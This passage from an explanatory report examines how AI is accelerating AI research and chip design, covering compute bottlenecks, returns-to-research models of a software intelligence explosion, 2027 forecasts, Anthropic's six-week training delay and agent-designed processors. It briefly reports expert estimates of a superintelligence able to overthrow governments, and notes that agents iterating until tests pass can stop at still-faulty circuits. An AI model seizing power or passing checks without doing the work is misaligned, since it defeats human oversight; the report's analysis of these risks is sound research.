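The table above assumes that labour can grow while compute stays the same, but a researcher with better judgement gets more out of each hour of computing. If AI made a laboratory's experiments 2.3 times as efficient, the worst-case speed would rise from 1.8 to 3.7, and the limit would rise from 2 to 4.6.

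Real laboratories would probably gain less. The problems in the test come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving, and they were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Models reached a given score much sooner, but their final scores have improved no faster since December 2025 than before. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, nor did any of the human submissions.

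One of their side experiments comes close to directly testing whether thinking can replace computing. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for results. It then used the chip about 1.38 times as efficiently, though the true effect could be anywhere from a slight loss to a doubling. The total cost of a run rose by 53%, because the model's thinking also requires chips.

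Unlike human researchers, agents use compute that could otherwise go to experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. A laboratory that is short of compute has to divide it between agents and experiments. Forethought's imagined laboratory always had enough to run both the copies and the experiments, so a real one might do worse than the researchers guessed.

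OpenAI also asked its researchers, in two separate questions, how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff. If researchers would find these two losses equally bad, and the elasticity is 1, the exponent is about 0.41 on labour and 0.59 on compute. Greenblatt's guess for labour was higher, at 0.55. But the same answers imply that the agents make a team's research only 1.23 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with how heavily researchers use them. The researchers probably didn't weigh the options that precisely.

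### What a doubled pace implies

Anthropic's recent progress is also evidence about the bottleneck. METR's central figures, combined with Greenblatt's division of progress between algorithms and larger training runs, imply that AI has made Anthropic's algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, this would have required extra compute, because more productive researchers alone could at most double the pace. Without extra compute, researchers would have had to become about six times as productive at an elasticity of 0.7, or a little over four times as productive at an elasticity of 1.

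The most pessimistic view of compute looks doubtful, but METR's figures are too uncertain to rule it out. Anthropic may also have moved more of its chips to experiments, in which case labour explains less of the acceleration. METR saw no sign of a major compute bottleneck in the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR was not confident of this. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

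Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI if AI has doubled the pace of progress. If a tenfold increase in labour produces a doubling, the exponent on labour is about 0.3, since 10^0.3 is 2. That looks like a severe compute bottleneck, but compute for experiments accounts for only part of it. Cotra gets to ten in three steps:

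1. Since larger training runs account for part of AI progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
2. Labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so the exponent on labour is 0.5. Researchers then have to be 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the previous figure.
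3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, it takes more labour to maintain it, and Cotra raises the figure to about 10.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speedup Anthropic's staff reported in October, but says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Greenblatt's formula, which has no third step, gives 5.3 for the same doubling. It would give 6.3 with Cotra's exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.55. So most of the gap between 5.3 and 10 comes from how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and relatively little comes from a disagreement about compute.

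## Would the gains build on themselves or fade?

How quickly ideas become harder to find matters even more over several years than it does in Cotra's estimate. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but we can't tell from one measurement whether the pace will keep rising. If the doubling was a one-time gain, ten years of progress at the old pace will take five. If the pace doubles again every year, the same progress will take a little over two years.

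### Effort against difficulty

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. AI counteracts this, because when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show how these forces combine. A laboratory has just enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months the chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AI researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives after a month and a half, and later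 ones arrive faster still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

Economists describe the same race with a standard model of technological growth:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, and the left side is its growth rate. *E* is research effort. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and *c* is a constant. The returns to research, *r*, are *λ* divided by *β*. This is how many times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. (If *λ* is 1, the equation makes *A* to the power *β* grow in line with all the effort so far, so doubling that total doubles *A* 1/*β* times.)

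Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Effort then grows in proportion to *A*, because more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *E* with *A*, and using *k* for the new constant, gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta} = k\,A^{\lambda(1-1/r)}$$

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays constant.

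With *λ* at 1, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 1 − 1/*r*. The growth rate therefore rises about 26% with each doubling at *r* = 1.5 and falls about 26% at *r* = 0.7. The table shows how many days each doubling would take if the first took 30.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 40 | 54 | 73 | 98 | 296 |
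| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 73 |

Duplicated work makes these changes smaller but doesn't move the dividing line. With *λ* at 0.5 and *r* at 1.5, the growth rate rises by 12% with each doubling instead of 26%.

There must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip, and *r* falls to zero at that limit. Efficiency therefore can't become infinite in less than five months, as the formula with *r* at 1.5 implies if taken literally. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives world population as a real example of such a loop. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, because more people also had more ideas for producing food. Growth has slowed since then.

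Progress that fades can still be fast for a while. In the table, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months even with *r* at 0.7. Forethought very roughly compares a gain of this size to a year of current AI progress, including progress from better chips and higher spending.

### How large is *r*?

A simple way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. Forethought warns against putting much trust in this figure.

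Epoch AI's more careful estimates for narrower fields have central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for making the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, and the estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. For language models, which matter most here, Forethought had only a preliminary analysis from Epoch AI, which suggested a value at least as high.

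Forethought then estimated that including gains from other sources, such as better tools for the finished model, might double *r*, because these gains multiply with gains in training efficiency. Including new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought lowered the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed set of chips, because researchers made all this progress while their compute was growing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reached a similar central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself if people don't slow it down, and a higher chance if AI also improves chips.

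It would be hard to justify much more confidence than that in either direction. At the bottom of Forethought's range, growth halves with each doubling of efficiency, and at the top it rises by 41%. The adjustments are also guesses, and they are large compared with the gap between 1.4 and the dividing line at 1.

The measurements have problems too. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. If a growing field attracted less able people, effort grew more slowly than the headcount and the estimate of *r* is too low. Better tools would make the estimate too high. The image recognition figure also describes the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running a trained model.

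The most serious criticism is about compute. If labour and compute contributed equally to past progress and grew at the same rate, half of that progress came from compute, and *r* would be half as large with fixed chips. Forethought cuts *r* by that amount. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, the cut should be larger. Growing compute also let researchers train models at new sizes, where nobody had yet made the easy improvements. With fixed chips there would be no new sizes, so ideas might run out faster than in the past.

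The main criticism from the other side is that software may have much more room to improve than these papers allow. When readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* raised this, its author replied that the uncertainty about the final limit was far wider than in the paper's simulations. A more distant limit would leave more time before *r* falls below 1, making a very large acceleration more likely.

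### While people still do part of the work

The condition on *r* applies only once AI does all the research. Until then, better software increases effort less than proportionally, because it does not add people. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the work, the number of people is fixed, and human and AI work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Effort then grows with *A* to the power *a*, and progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1/*a*. If AI does half the work, *r* has to be above 2, the top of Forethought's range.

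But *a* also changes. By Amdahl's law, if AI takes over half of a researcher's work and does it almost instantly, the researcher works twice as fast. If AI later takes over half of what is left, the researcher's speed doubles again. Each gain happens only once, but a series of them looks like a pace that keeps rising. Progress could therefore accelerate for years even with *r* below 1, and start to slow only when nothing was left to automate.

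Anthropic's recent acceleration is therefore poor evidence about *r*. According to thezvi, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration. That is relevant to the next year or so, when AI will still be taking over new tasks, but less so to what happens afterwards.

The last step to full automation could bring an especially large gain. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expects the number to reach the millions by the time AI can do all the research. With that many copies doing research, software efficiency might double every one or two months instead of about every six. The first such AI may be very slow, though. If it needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

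### The time it takes to train a model

The table also leaves out the months it can take to train a new model. If every improvement needed a new three-month training run, a laboratory could produce only four generations of models a year, however good its AI researchers were.

Forethought expects training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. Some improvements, such as better tools or a short period of extra training, can be added to an existing model. Laboratories could also shorten their runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If each run were shorter than the last, training time would never set a fixed limit on the pace of progress.

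The shorter run leaves the laboratory with a weaker model, since it could have used the full factor of 30 to make the model more powerful. Progress can still speed up if *r* is well above 1, but if *r* is only slightly above 1, giving up part of every gain might make progress slow down.

### Forecasts that moved to 2027

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) combined the software and hardware loops in one model. In the model, AI gradually took over tasks, which increased research effort and brought the next tasks within reach. Davidson's central guess was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. The results depended heavily on how much compute it would take to train the more capable AI, a number Davidson had to guess.

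The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

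These forecasts extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, although nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore switched to a method they preferred, extrapolating the growth in how much AI speeds up engineers, but their forecast dates hardly changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic had changed their forecasts a great deal. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The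 group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their reason was that AI alone seemed to be making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reached five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of predicting what comes next:

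| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of their speedup | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that the software loop accelerates | 2027 |
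| Keep only those runs of their own model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The six dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent evidence, since several rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures. The earliest date is the least convincing. It relies only on runs that match an outcome to which the model assigned less than a 4% chance. This assumes that the world took an unusual path, but the model may instead be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the model, but could not reach strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

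METR's uncertainty matters even more, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, it makes progress 1.24 times as fast, which is within the range Ryan Greenblatt expected for 2026 before the assessment. There would then be little reason to move any dates.

### Christiano's lectures, and slower forecasts

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three public lectures from November 2026, in which Christiano predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. In a separate interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence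 powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano was speaking personally, and told the lecture audience that any number for the risk of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it.

Part of Christiano's argument is an analogy with mathematics, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Christiano argued that AI led to more mathematical advances in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. Christiano accepted that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but said it also gets far more investment.

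The analogy with mathematics is good evidence that AI can overtake the experts in a field very suddenly, but weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A computer can check a proof without running any experiments, and a new theorem seldom makes the next AI better at finding theorems. The surge in mathematics looks more like the large one-time gain from automation than like a loop with *r* above 1.

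Other well-informed people expect slower progress, though some expect it to be only slightly slower. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's assessment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

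Ege Erdil's forecasts are further from the AI Futures Project's. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He also co-wrote the Epoch AI research behind the estimates of *r*, so a person can accept those estimates without expecting an early date.

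Naam argues from company records that progress will be slower. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. These records cover only four months at one company, and METR studied a different company. Still, both findings could be right if AI is improving much faster on tasks that a computer can grade than on ordinary research work. In that case, forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are probably too early, because such a researcher would have to be good at both kinds of work.

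### Why a six-week delay might cost two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks. This is a rare opportunity to see what the takeoff models imply about a particular decision. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the start moved from November to January so that Anthropic could improve its security and alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new leading model in research on making models more capable.

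Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the postponed run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The delay is so small because Anthropic's researchers can still use the current models to look for better algorithms during the six weeks, and Anthropic can presumably use the chips reserved for the training run for other work. The run that starts in January can then include whatever the researchers have found. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made progress 6% faster than the current one, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

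Anthropic would lose more time if the new model were a bigger improvement. A model that made progress 50% faster would set Anthropic back three weeks if it arrived six weeks late. If this run were to produce the first dangerous model, the delay could be close to the full six weeks. The median of two to three days therefore depends on the assumption that no single training run matters very much.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In the same modelling, keeping the 14-day rule throughout the takeoff delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. If that wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar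 work by three and a half to five months.

A fixed wait works like extra training time, so it matters most when progress is fastest and would hardly be noticeable when progress is slow. With *r* at 1.5, the fifth doubling in the table takes 12 days, less than the 14 days Anthropic has promised to wait.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week figure, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, because only the company knows when it had planned to start. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, since Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned in October a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The effect on progress is even harder to check, because a change of a few days is far too small to show up in an estimate as uncertain as METR's.

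## Which parts of chip design can AI do?

A delay of a few weeks would hardly be noticeable in the hardware loop. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that bringing a leading chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with a team of hundreds. They describe these figures as widely accepted, though all three work for Verkor, a start-up that builds AI agents for chip design, and so have an interest in making the usual process look slow. To shorten that time much, AI has to help with the stages that take up most of it.

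### From specification to tape-out

1. Specification: the team decides what the chip has to do, how fast it should be and how much power it may use.
2. Architecture: senior engineers divide the chip into parts, such as memories and arithmetic units, and decide how data moves between them.
3. Hardware description code: engineers write code that says exactly what the circuits in each part do.
4. Verification: engineers write tests, simulate the chip and look for cases in which it behaves wrongly.
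5. Synthesis: software turns the code into a network of logic gates, using a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells.
6. Floorplanning: engineers or software decide where the large blocks go.
7. Placement and wiring: software finds a position for every cell and connects them all.
8. Final checks: engineers confirm that signals arrive in time, that the layout obeys the factory's rules and that it matches the intended circuit.
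9. Tape-out: the design goes to the factory.

In practice, engineers go back and forth between these stages. If a wire is too long for its signal to arrive in time, they may have to change the code, then test, synthesise and wire that part again. Krishna and colleagues call such changes just before tape-out the most expensive and painful part of the process.

They also write that each of the main steps can take as much labour as a major software project. Good figures for single stages are scarce, except for verification. Verification takes about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry. By Amdahl's law, such a project would go only about twice as fast if AI did everything except verification instantly. This is a rough limit, because teams start verifying a chip long before they finish designing it.

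### Why verification takes so long

A software company can fix a mistake after release with an update, but a chip maker has to manufacture the chip again. A set of masks (the stencils a factory uses to print the circuits) costs more than $30 million for the newest processes, by one estimate in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Engineers therefore try to find every mistake before tape-out.

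Engineers cannot test a chip design on every possible input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. Verkor's agent designed such a circuit and tested it on 918,000 of them, which took up most of its effort. A whole processor is much harder to test because what it does also depends on what it did before. Simulation is also slow, and the recordings that engineers search for the cause of a fault can reach hundreds of gigabytes.

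In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, suggests in the study that chips have become harder to verify because they combine more processors, software and security features, though the survey can't prove this. Siemens sells verification software, so it gains if customers worry about verification.

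Most of these teams already use AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents say they use it for verification beyond trials, mainly to find the causes of faults, write tests and measure what the tests have covered, but only 9.0% use it broadly across verification. Because the chips themselves have changed, the drop in first-time success doesn't show that AI makes chips worse, but AI has clearly not been enough to offset the added difficulty.

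### Tools that search for better circuits

Chip makers were using AI to search for better circuits and layouts before language models could write useful code. A search tool changes a design, measures the result and learns which kinds of change help. It suits problems with a numerical goal, such as reducing area or delay.

Nvidia's work on adders is a good example. The highest digit of a sum can depend on all the digits below it, because each may pass on a carry. If *x*₀ to *x*₃ stand for what four digit positions contribute to the carries, and ∘ is the operation that combines two of them, the circuit can work out the last carry in either of two ways:

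$$x_3 \circ (x_2 \circ (x_1 \circ x_0)) = (x_3 \circ x_2) \circ (x_1 \circ x_0)$$

On the left, three operations have to happen one after another. On the right, the circuit can compute both brackets at the same time, so the result is ready after two steps. But the adder also needs the carries for the lower positions, and the faster version needs four components instead of three to produce them all. Designers face this trade-off between speed and area throughout the circuit, and with 32 inputs there are up to 2^465 possible arrangements.

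In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to search these arrangements. The network starts from a known adder and adds or removes one component at a time. After each move, ordinary design software turns the arrangement into gates and calculates its area and delay, and the network receives a reward for reducing either. The software takes 36 seconds for each 64-bit design, and a training run has 100,000 or more moves. Running them one after another would take at least six weeks, so Nvidia ran 192 copies of the software at once. The best 64-bit adders were up to 30.2% smaller than earlier designs of the same speed, and the best 32-bit adders were up to 16.0% smaller.

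Earlier researchers had saved time by scoring designs with a simple formula. Roy and colleagues tried this too, but the designs that did well on the formula got significantly worse once real design software had processed them. They therefore had to score the network's designs with the software, which was slower. The network did not optimise power consumption, because simulating that would have taken even longer.

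Nvidia also automated the layout of standard cells. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it needs new versions of about 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, is quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* as saying that this used to take eight people about ten months, and that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one chip.

One part of NVCell searches for a good arrangement of the transistors in a cell, and another part connects them. The connections usually break some of the factory's rules, such as how close two wires may be. A neural network then fixes these violations by adding short pieces of wire. It gets a small penalty for each piece it adds and a large reward for each violation it removes. Nvidia trained this network on a single cell, and it worked on every other cell the company tried because the violations form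 similar local patterns in all of them.

The published results are good but less sweeping than Dally's summary. *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) reports error-free layouts for 92% of more than 1,000 cells. Of these, 15% were narrower than the versions in the existing library, fewer than 2% were wider, and the rest were the same width. People still had to lay out the other 8%, plus all the taller cells, which the program couldn't handle. Nvidia has improved NVCell since then, so the overnight figure may well be right for the current version.

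Eight people working for ten months put in 80 person-months. A team of 200 working for two years puts in 4,800, so NVCell would save such a project less than 2% of its labour. It could shorten the schedule by a larger share if the rest of the team would otherwise have to wait for the new cells.

Most other companies get search tools as part of design software from Synopsys or Cadence. An engineer supplies a design and its targets, and the tool tries many ways of placing and wiring it, using earlier runs to choose what to try next. Both companies announced in 2023 and 2024 that hundreds of chip designs had been completed with these tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. The sellers' own figures show how common the tools are but don't measure how much they helped. Google applied a similar method to floorplanning, and researchers still argue about how well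 it worked.

The two kinds of AI can also work together. In *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), a language model proposed which transistors a layout program should keep close together, and some cells came out up to 19.4% smaller.

### Language models that write circuits

Hardware description code looks like software but describes circuits. In an ordinary program, the lines `a = b` and `b = a` run in order and leave both variables with the old value of *b*. In Verilog, `a <= b` and `b <= a` take effect at the same tick of the chip's clock, so they swap the values. Language models have seen far more software than Verilog and sometimes mix the two up. Verkor's agent once reasoned that a signal would get through a circuit faster if fewer lines of code depended on one another. It noticed the mistake only when the design software reported the actual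 timing.

AI models have little good hardware code to learn from, as *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out. Chip companies keep theirs secret. A large chip maker can train on its own code, an advantage that an AI laboratory can't easily buy. Nvidia trained in-house models called ChipNeMo and BugNeMo on the documents and code for every graphics chip it has designed. Dally says in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* that junior designers now ask ChipNeMo questions they used to ask senior colleagues. That probably saves the senior engineers some time, but Dally gave no figure.

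Scores on hardware benchmarks rose quickly in 2026. CVDP, the hardest widely used one, has 783 human-written problems, including changing existing code, writing tests and fixing bugs. In March, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) described the best models' scores on CVDP as relatively low. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng et al., 2026) reports that by June an Nvidia system called HORIZON had solved every problem in nine of CVDP's categories.

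HORIZON does for circuits roughly what AlphaEvolve does for programs. A person writes down the goal, some background knowledge and the test that a design has to pass. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 then edits the code, simulates it, reads the errors and tries again, without any further help. It keeps a version only if it passes the test. Some of the results:

| Task | Solved in the first round | Further rounds until all were solved |
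|---|---|---|
| Verilog-Eval: short exercises | 86.2% | 2 |
| RTLLM: code from a description | 78.0% | 2 |
| CVDP: fixing bugs | 25.7% | 13 |
| CVDP: code from a specification | 19.2% | 24 |
| CVDP: changing existing code | 10.9% | 36 |
| CVDP: completing unfinished code | 3.2% | 82 |

The perfect final scores show that an agent can eventually pass a test it can rerun without limit, but not that its circuits are correct. *GateTruth* (2026) planted faults in correct designs from the RTLLM benchmark, and the benchmark's own tests caught only about 56% of them. Some of the faults may have been harmless, so the tests may be a little better than this suggests. But an agent that keeps changing its code until the tests pass can easily stop at a circuit that is still wrong. Yu and colleagues say they have not solved hardware design, and they expect the quality of verification to become one of the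 main problems.

Other evaluations give less impressive results. *Trace2Skill* (2026) tested the agents Claude Code and Codex on 24 CVDP tasks that involved larger projects, and each solved 12. Counting a third agent's results as well, the agents succeeded in 13 of 18 attempts to write code from a specification, but in only 8 of 18 attempts to fix a bug and 5 of 18 attempts to complete existing code. Difficulty with existing code is a weakness for real work, since most chips start from an earlier design.

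Large designs are also harder than small ones. *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026) tested four models on repairing 125 faulty designs written in C or C++, which software can convert into circuits. The models repaired 81% to 93% of the compact designs at the first attempt but only 6% to 45% of the large encryption circuits, although both groups contained the same mix of bugs. One reason may be that a large design is too long for a model to read at once. *LACE* (2026) gives the example of an open-source processor core of more than 243,000 tokens, nearly twice the limit of some models. Agents can work around this limit by keeping notes and opening only the files they need, and Verkor reports no particular trouble with millions of lines of Verilog.

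### Processors designed by agents

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, took 12 hours to turn a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a small processor core called VerCore. Krishna and colleagues believe no agent had done this before.

The agent first wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote each part of the processor together with tests. It checked the whole processor by running the same programs on its design and on Spike, an existing simulator of RISC-V, the open instruction set that VerCore uses. In one run, the third result went to the wrong place. The agent searched the recording of that run and found that after a jump to another part of the program, the processor still carried out an instruction it should have skipped. Once everything matched Spike, the agent worked on speed, making a new layout after each change to check whether the signals arrived in time.

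Spike served the same purpose as Bun's old test suite did in the move to Rust, but a team designing a new kind of chip would have to write its own simulator. The specification also had to be very precise. When Verkor left out the limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor.

VerCore measures about 0.003 square millimetres without its memory caches, whereas the largest commercial chips measure about 800. It runs at 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz, and Verkor compares its speed to that of a cheap Intel Celeron from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it, and the layout uses an academic model of a factory process, as Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. The language models behind the agent may also have seen public RISC-V designs during training. Krishna and colleagues dismiss that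 objection, but it is fair because a simple five-stage processor is a standard exercise for students.

The next project by Krishna and colleagues gives a better answer. In the spring of 2026, a new version of the agent spent 80 hours on VerTQ, a circuit that compresses a language model's working memory while the model writes its answer. Google had announced the compression method only in March, and they knew of no existing hardware for it. VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units. The agent laid it out to run at a clock speed of 125 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

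VerTQ also shows how slow tests limit an agent. Verkor had few servers for simulation, so the agent could test the complete system on only 64 tokens of text, while a test of realistic length would use about 32,000. Verkor had also told the agent to skip error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

Another start-up, Architect Labs, claims more. It says that two people wrote the specification for an AI chip called Redwood and its AI designed and verified the rest in under two weeks. In an August 2026 press release, the company calls the design "production-worthy". Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA but hasn't yet been made as a chip, so the company's claim that it does 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer is a projection.

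In November the company presented Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture that its agents had designed. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture, or 3.83 times as much on the 15 programs that the AI had not tuned. Neither company has shown a manufactured chip, so the hardest test of these designs is still to come. Only one in twenty professional teams in the Siemens survey got a manufactured chip right the first time.

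The large suppliers are moving in the same direction. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that Synopsys plans to make generally available by the end of 2026. Dally also expects agents to divide the work as human teams do now, but says AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people. He says verification is the stage Nvidia would most like to shorten.

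### OpenAI's nine months

Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run its models, is the best existing example of language models helping to design a large chip. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed to be a record for an advanced chip of this type. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credited AI with making that schedule possible. People remained responsible for the architecture.

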